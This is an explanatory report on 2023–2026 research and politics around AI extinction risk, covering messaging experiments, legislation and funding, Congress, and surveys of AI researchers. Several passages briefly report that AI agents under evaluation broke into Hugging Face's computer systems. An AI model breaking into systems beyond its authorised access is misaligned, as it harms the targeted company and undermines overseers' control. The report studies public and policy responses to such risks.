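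She also reported that awareness increased in 40% of participants, meaning that they newly listed AI among the likely causes of extinction or moved it up their list. This figure is less reliable than the averages because it counts everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down. It would therefore include people who happened to rank AI higher the second time for no particular reason.

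The study had no control group either, and demand effects are likely when people answer the same question just before and just after a film about extinction. The same problem affects *AI x-risk in the news*, a follow-up in which an item from *The Economist* raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The problem is worse in *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot in which 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on educational material, because people are poor at reporting changes in their own views.

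In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment she ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group that read nothing or to one of three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. One article described only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

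The frightening article raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the top rating of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article also found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that each emotion was tested with only one article, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

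In all of these studies, participants answered right after reading or watching. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Much less persisted in a large study of persuasion on other subjects, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Conversations with an AI system shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first, but only 1.9 points remained at a later follow-up. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If Georgiadis's increase of 6.8 points faded by half, 3.4 points would remain; if it faded as the AI system's effect did, only about 1 point would. A single article or video probably has little lasting effect by itself, but people hear real warnings repeatedly, and none of these experiments tested months of repetition.

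### An audience that already agreed

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave to identical questions before and after the event.

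The average estimated chance of extinction, or of similarly permanent disempowerment, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

During the event, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Among 89 people, that is a net gain of about two, and only six had not already agreed. The share who *strongly* agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%. In a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. The two groups differ in age and answered two years apart, but the 53-point gap between them before the event is much larger than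 the 3-point change during it.

Self-selection is the most likely reason for much of that gap. People chose whether to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and then whether to fill in two surveys. Those who thought the idea absurd probably stayed at home, and those who came may have been unusually open to the argument. The 96% therefore describes one audience, and we can't infer from it how the talk would affect a typical American.

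Without a control group, even the effect on this audience is uncertain. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker, or because an hour's thought about any danger makes it seem more likely. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and social pressure. The difference between newcomers and experts is the most interesting finding, but it could simply reflect that people with settled opinions rarely change them in an evening.

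### What people say would make them act

Advocates want people to sign petitions, call their representatives and vote, which takes more than concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI as ways to prompt such action, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 and weighted the sample by characteristics including education and presidential vote.

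The study used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. For each question, they picked the message most likely and the message least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. Messages scored highest if people often picked them as most likely to make them act and rarely as least likely.

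Of the six message themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. The weapons theme scored better even though a large-scale AI-designed plague could also threaten human survival, which suggests that vagueness may have hurt the existential messages more than the size of the danger did.

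Because people can't rate everything highly, the method is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works. Any of the six themes could rank first without leading people to contact their representatives, or rank last despite doing so. Only a control group could show whether the messages have an effect. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, so a single message can shift a theme's average, as happened when one badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health.

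No one in the survey signed or sent anything, and people's predictions about their own behaviour are unreliable. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 and found that interventions that changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36. (A standard deviation is the typical distance from the average.) Participants in those experiments had formed an intention, while the survey's respondents only said which of four messages would be most likely to move them.

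People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which won the survey, may therefore lead to more retraining than political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of existential messages to three tendencies: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. The avoidance of death reminders is somewhat at odds with Johanna's results, since her frightening article increased both perceived risk and support for a pause. Readers may still have put the subject out of their minds the next day.

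### Making a distant danger feel close

Experiments on other policies are relevant to the third explanation, that extinction feels too remote. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a system that helps people write stories about their own lives in an imagined future (*The As-If Machine*, October 2026). The system writes an opening scene based on each participant's description of their circumstances. As the participant continues the story, a language model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

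The first experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding. One group of 333 used the system to write about the cuts, imagining that they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because fewer had been trained. Of the rest, some read a professionally written story about science, while others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

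| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt, against the written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Both issues came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but people's policy views changed much more on satellites. Perhaps people have firmer views on science funding, which is a more partisan subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues also used a different and longer set of attitude questions in the second experiment, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, making people feel that something could happen to them did not reliably change what they wanted the government to do.

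Neither experiment was about AI risk. Extinction would be a harder test because the narrator of a story about it can't describe living with the consequences.

Telling people that a threat from AI is closer seems to do little to raise their concern, even when the threat is to jobs. In March 2024 the political scientist Anil Menon and a colleague told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read about the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about the later ones. Near harms may still raise more concern than remote ones, but telling people that a harm is near is apparently not enough.

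A real event may persuade people more than warnings from well-known figures do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that agents OpenAI was evaluating broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. The message in the first round relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". The break-in was also in the news between the rounds, so some of the effect may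 have come from the coverage.

### Speak of extinction, or of nearer harms?

Advocates of stricter AI rules disagree about which danger to emphasize. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with jobs, children and relationships. Besides their message test, they cite internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the first international AI safety summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They argue that rules to address such cases, including safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, would also help against catastrophic risks. This approach might also reach some people who reject the extinction statement. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26% of Americans disagreed with it, and 36% of those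 said that other priorities mattered more.

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised concern about extinction without consistently reducing concern about present harms. This gives some support to advocates who prefer to speak plainly about extinction, because it suggests they are not making the public care less about bias or lost jobs. The share of people who name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction has also grown since 2022, while warnings of extinction were prominent, but nobody knows how much of the growth the warnings caused.

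In the discussion under Georgiadis's results, one reader did not want to measure success by how many people "have a new nightmare to stress them out". Someone replied that people have a right to know, and that many would be furious to learn that somebody had deliberately kept them uninformed about climate change. Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about jobs risk the same anger if the public finds out.

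Warnings about AI and jobs can also mislead. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses the polling firm Blue Rose Research of testing how well a false claim about AI and employment would move voters towards the Democrats. Message tests measure how persuasive a claim is, whether or not it is true.

How useful a campaign about children is depends on what the campaigners want governments to do. Tests, audits and liability rules make sense to a parent who has never thought about superintelligence. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign could lead to nothing more than age limits on chatbots. They base their hope of wider rules on an analogy with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda. Campaigners who want an international halt to superintelligence have less to gain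 from this approach, because harm to children from chatbots is a reason to make chatbots safer but hardly a reason to stop all work on more capable systems.

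## What governments have done about the risk

Three well-known theories describe how public concern turns into government action. In 2003 the American sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of opinion and policy. He found that opinion affected policy about three quarters of the time. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered to voters, and it remained substantial when researchers allowed for interest groups. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what the solution would cost and loses interest. Agencies founded during the alarm usually outlast it, and public interest can return. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act during short "policy windows", when officials recognise a problem, specialists have already worked out a proposal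 and the political mood is favourable.

Burstein's theory implies that governments will do little about the risk of extinction from AI, because so few voters rank it highly. Downs's implies a burst of activity that fades as the costs become clear. Kingdon's would lead us to look for times when alarm was high but the proposals or the politics were not ready. In hindsight, any of these theories can be made to fit almost any history, so the details of the record matter.

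### Laws, declarations and bills

The table lists major official acts since 2023, with two American bills for comparison.

| Act | Extinction or loss of control in the text | Force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Evasion of human control, within a definition | Binding on agencies; reporting duties for developers of the largest models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
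| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Issues of control" and "catastrophic" harm | None | 28 countries and the EU signed; more summits followed |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | Loss of control, in the accompanying code of practice | Binding, with fines | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement a year later |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties; developers had to be able to shut models down | Would have been binding | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
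| California's SB 53, 2025 | Loss of control | Binding on large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Models acting without meaningful human oversight | Binding on large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 2938, 2025 | "Existential threats to humanity" and loss of human oversight | Would be binding | No floor debate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Would be binding | In committee |
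| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | None | Next exchange due by November |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | Six companies signed |

The two bills contain the plainest language. S. 2938, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme. According to the text on congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no floor debate on the bill.

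None of the enacted laws in the table makes a company's duties depend on a risk of extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Leaving out extinction matters less than it may seem, because a company that prevents a model from escaping its control and killing 51 people has also prevented it from escaping and killing everyone. But the omission makes it hard to tell what motivated legislators. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes SB 1047 as aimed largely at existential risk, but a legislator could have voted for it with only bioweapons and power stations in mind.

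When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in a dangerous setting. He did not dismiss catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to build in a way to shut their models down. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

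In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It required officials to assess several such threats, including emerging technologies, but placed no duties on AI companies. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024 and included AI in it.

### From Bletchley to Paris

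Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after hundreds of experts and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. Before the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament.

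The US Senate held three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. A Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on overseeing AI, including one about journalism and one about election deepfakes. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the six hearings for signs of industry influence. In 2024 four senators published a plan for legislation, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). It asked committees to work out the likelihood and dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties then introduced what Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators intro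 bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks* calls the first detailed bill to deal only with the extreme risks of frontier AI. Congress did not enact the plan's proposals or the bill.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. The summits' names also shifted away from safety, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in 2026. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

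*A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, a LessWrong forum commentary by a writer who takes the danger seriously, describes a May 2025 hearing at which the senators and Sam Altman of OpenAI talked mostly about winning a race with China. The writer heard almost no mention of catastrophic risk and none of existential risk. Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier, now said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

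Some members of Congress still raised the subject. At a House hearing about China the following month, quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether a state that lost control of its AI could "give rise to an independent AGI or ASI [artificial superintelligence] actor". The Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. In July, although competition with China had become the official priority, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

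Downs's cycle fits this period only loosely. In his account the public tires of a problem, but Pew found the same share of Americans mainly concerned about AI in 2023 and in 2026. The change in 2025 came from a new government.

### September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Within a week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote in a viral post that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

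Members of both parties reacted. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing on the risks. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the matter "scary stuff". A policy adviser told the newspaper that most politicians had never heard from a researcher, although they had an opportunity in July 2023, when Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field, testified to the Senate.

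President Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction and worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI", according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that four days later, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives had called for a slower pace, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. It also reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that nobody should rush AI legislation. However, Trump had earlier spoken in favour of "kill switches", ways of shutting down an AI system that behaves dangerously.

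The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the details of the bill that Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 and 24 September:

- It defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields of thought, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
- It bans such systems permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations.
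- It pauses work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has written safety rules.

Superintelligence is hard to define in legislation. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the criteria include speeding up AI research, getting into secured computer systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to stop it. If meeting one criterion is enough, the ban could cover existing systems, since AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face's computers in July.

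Sanders wanted the bill to become a campaign issue and said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). He had already shared a stage with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, at a forum on 15 September. According to Common Dreams, he said there that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties.

Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a narrower bill under which developers would test their models with government experts. People close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Thune had described the bill to Reuters in July, so the resignation can't have been the original motive. The warning probably sped up work already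 under way, as Kingdon's theory would suggest. The House, however, had only one week left in session before the elections. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Diplomacy moved faster because it involved few firm commitments. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, three years after another Anthropic founder, Jack Clark, spoke at the Council's first meeting on AI. Two days later the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord,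 which has no legal force. The companies promised to "self-police", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

### How many legislators take it seriously

Two people have used language models to survey what every member of Congress has said about AI. In *What Washington says about AGI*, Roe (2026) used one model to find public statements and another to score them. In January, about 20 of the 535 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotation about AI for 151 members. Roughly a third of the members on Roe's list were worried mainly about losing a race with China. Those most concerned about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats, though the list also included Republicans such as Hawley.

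In November, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress, 30% of all members, who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. The eightfold difference from Roe's count is not a reliable measure of the increase, because the two used different criteria and an election changed the membership in between. Roe scored belief in AGI, while Amram scored concern about catastrophe, which is a lower bar than extinction. Amram checked the model's grades for nearly every senator but less thoroughly for the House. Some increase is still likely, given how many members spoke up for the first time in September.

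The parties have grown further apart on how to regulate AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found that views largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that much of the bipartisanship he had seen when he arrived in 2023 had "ground to a halt". There are prominent exceptions. Hawley is investigating OpenAI, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

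Legislators elsewhere talk mostly about AI's nearer harms, as far as anyone has measured. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53% of what they said about threats, and employers' control over workers another 20%. The study left out speeches unrelated to work, so it can't show how often members mentioned extinction.

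### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter rules.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
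|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which took Public First's total from the group itself. Two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided at the time. The advocates of stricter rules spent more, though they are usually portrayed as outmatched, and their largest corporate ally is an AI company. Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections.

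Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave widely to candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. More than two fifths of the $50.7 million the groups spent on primaries went to a single contest in New York, where Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested, and that the network's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it.

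The groups may also have got less from their spending than they hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that linked committees in South Carolina spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

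Safety groups also lobby between elections. ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff and helped constituents send over 195,000 messages in favour of prohibiting superintelligence. These figures don't measure what effect the lobbying had.

### After the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, with a few undecided, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

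Several winning candidates had talked about extinction or superintelligence. Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate from Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their creation risks human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, will join the House. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona representative, asked her party the day after the vote to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

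More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee leaders lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader rather than Chris Van Hollen, who had called for mandatory safeguards and backed a joint committee.

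The first measures to advance dealt with other problems. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up an energy bill with protections for customers against the electricity costs of data centres. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to China to the annual defence bill. The limits could slow Chinese AI development, but the reasons for them were espionage and military rivalry, not loss of control over AI.

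### Why so little has passed

The low priority voters give to extinction risk explains which AI measures move first. Voters in more than 40 places approved limits on data centres, and Congress soon turned to electricity costs. But low priority doesn't explain why California, New York and the EU passed rules that cover loss of control, since there is no sign that voters there had made it a priority. Legislators face little pressure to act on an issue that few voters follow, but they are also fairly free to act if they want to.

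Policy also doesn't simply follow public preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals that put safety first did 12 percentage points better than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features, who should regulate and at what level. Of the approaches they compared, the American one fitted these preferences worst, including those of Americans. The proposals concerned workplaces, policing and war, so the result may not apply to extinction. It is consistent with Burstein's finding that public opinion has less influence on policy when people don't feel strongly about the issue.

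Trump cites rivalry with China to explain his administration's policy, and it does explain much of it. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The reasoning is that nobody in a race dares to slow down first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats this as a collective action problem and concludes that only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments could stop the race. But the United States and China were already rivals in 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden issued his order. Rivalry seems to limit how far governments will go alone, but leaders decide whether to use it as a reason for doing nothing.

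Industry lobbying is harder to assess because companies want different things. IBM argued in 2024 that courts should hold developers liable for harm and that governments should not license models, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). OpenAI lobbied for mandatory national rules in September 2026 while its president was funding a network that prefers light rules. Van Hollen alleges an "implicit deal" in which technology investors backed Trump in return for a free hand. The donations are public, but nobody has produced evidence of a deal, and Trump might hold the same views without the money. Lobbyists can be effective without a deal, because a bill has to pass the House, the Senate and the president, and its opponents need to block it at only one of those stages.

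Officials also get conflicting advice. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials dismissed predictions of doom as part of a recurring panic about data centres the same week Coxon's warning reached Congress. A president who doubts the danger can easily find experts who agree with him. This disagreement might excuse delaying a ban, but it is a weaker reason to reject audits and incident reports, which would help show who is right.

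The Congress of 2023 and 2024 is the best test of these explanations. The president issued his own AI order, congressional leaders organised a dozen briefings and forums, and the two parties had not yet hardened their positions. Congress still passed no law on the safety of advanced models, so Trump and his donors can't be the whole cause. In Kingdon's terms, there was an open policy window, but members had no agreed proposal to pass.

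Congress now has too many proposed remedies before it, including a permanent ban, a pause, kill switches, government testing, independent audits, legal liability and criminal penalties for executives. Some of these are compatible, but members who think superintelligence would kill everyone see little value in incident reports, and those who think the danger is exaggerated won't vote for a ban.

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to hold even a moderate coalition together. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the summer of 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would provide for independent audits and let the commerce secretary halt work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes,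 and she may go ahead without him.

She would need support from other Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus of 56. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone voted, that would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, though the House number would be lower if Democrats won undecided seats.

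## Surveys and forecasts by AI researchers and other experts

Legislators who want an expert view of the danger soon come across a single figure from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The figure was 5% until September 2026 and is now 10%.

| Survey | Answers analysed | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
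|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The first two surveys went to authors at two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), describes the third, for which AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of six leading venues. The fourth survey used the same six venues, and AI Impacts published its results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, and that AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake.

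### Four ways of asking

Katja Grace has led all four surveys. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) lists three versions of the main question, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one version at random. In a separate question, all respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI.

| Wording | Median, 2023 |
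|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Share of the 100% given to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example | 5% |

The third result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the group's answers were inconsistent. YouGov's respondents made a similar mistake about nuclear war in 2023, and researchers who publish at the best conferences in their field are apparently no less prone to it.

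None of the four wordings covers extinction alone. A researcher who thinks AI will leave people alive but permanently powerless should answer the first three with a high probability. Grace says that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, since some respondents wrote in other disasters. Newspapers have often misreported the survey as showing that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction.

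### Median and mean

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70%. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 146, so the mean is 14.6%, and nearly half of that comes from the one answer of 70%.

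The actual answers in 2023 had a similar distribution. The 1,321 people who answered the generally worded question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, though it was about a third of the actual mean. Which number is more useful depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical researcher but doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are. The mean includes the minority who think disaster is likely, so its value as a forecast depends heavily on whether they have good reasons or are wrong.

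In the fourth survey, the median for the general wording doubled to 10%, while the mean rose two points to 18.3%. The median can jump like this because people answer in round numbers. If two of the three researchers who said 5% in the example change to 10%, the median rises from 5% to 10% and the mean rises by one point. When AI Impacts pooled its three wordings, 51% of 1,489 people gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. If the 51% had been two points lower, the median of the pooled answers would have been below 10%. The doubling is therefore a smaller change than it sounds, and some of it may come from a change in who replied.

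### Who answers

Most people who get the invitation ignore it. If worried researchers are keener to reply, the survey exaggerates the worry. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Suppose a share *p* of all researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and they are three times as likely to reply as the rest. The survey will then show

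3p / (3p + 1 − p)

With *p* at 20%, this comes to 43%, which is close to what AI Impacts found. A strong enough bias could double the figure.

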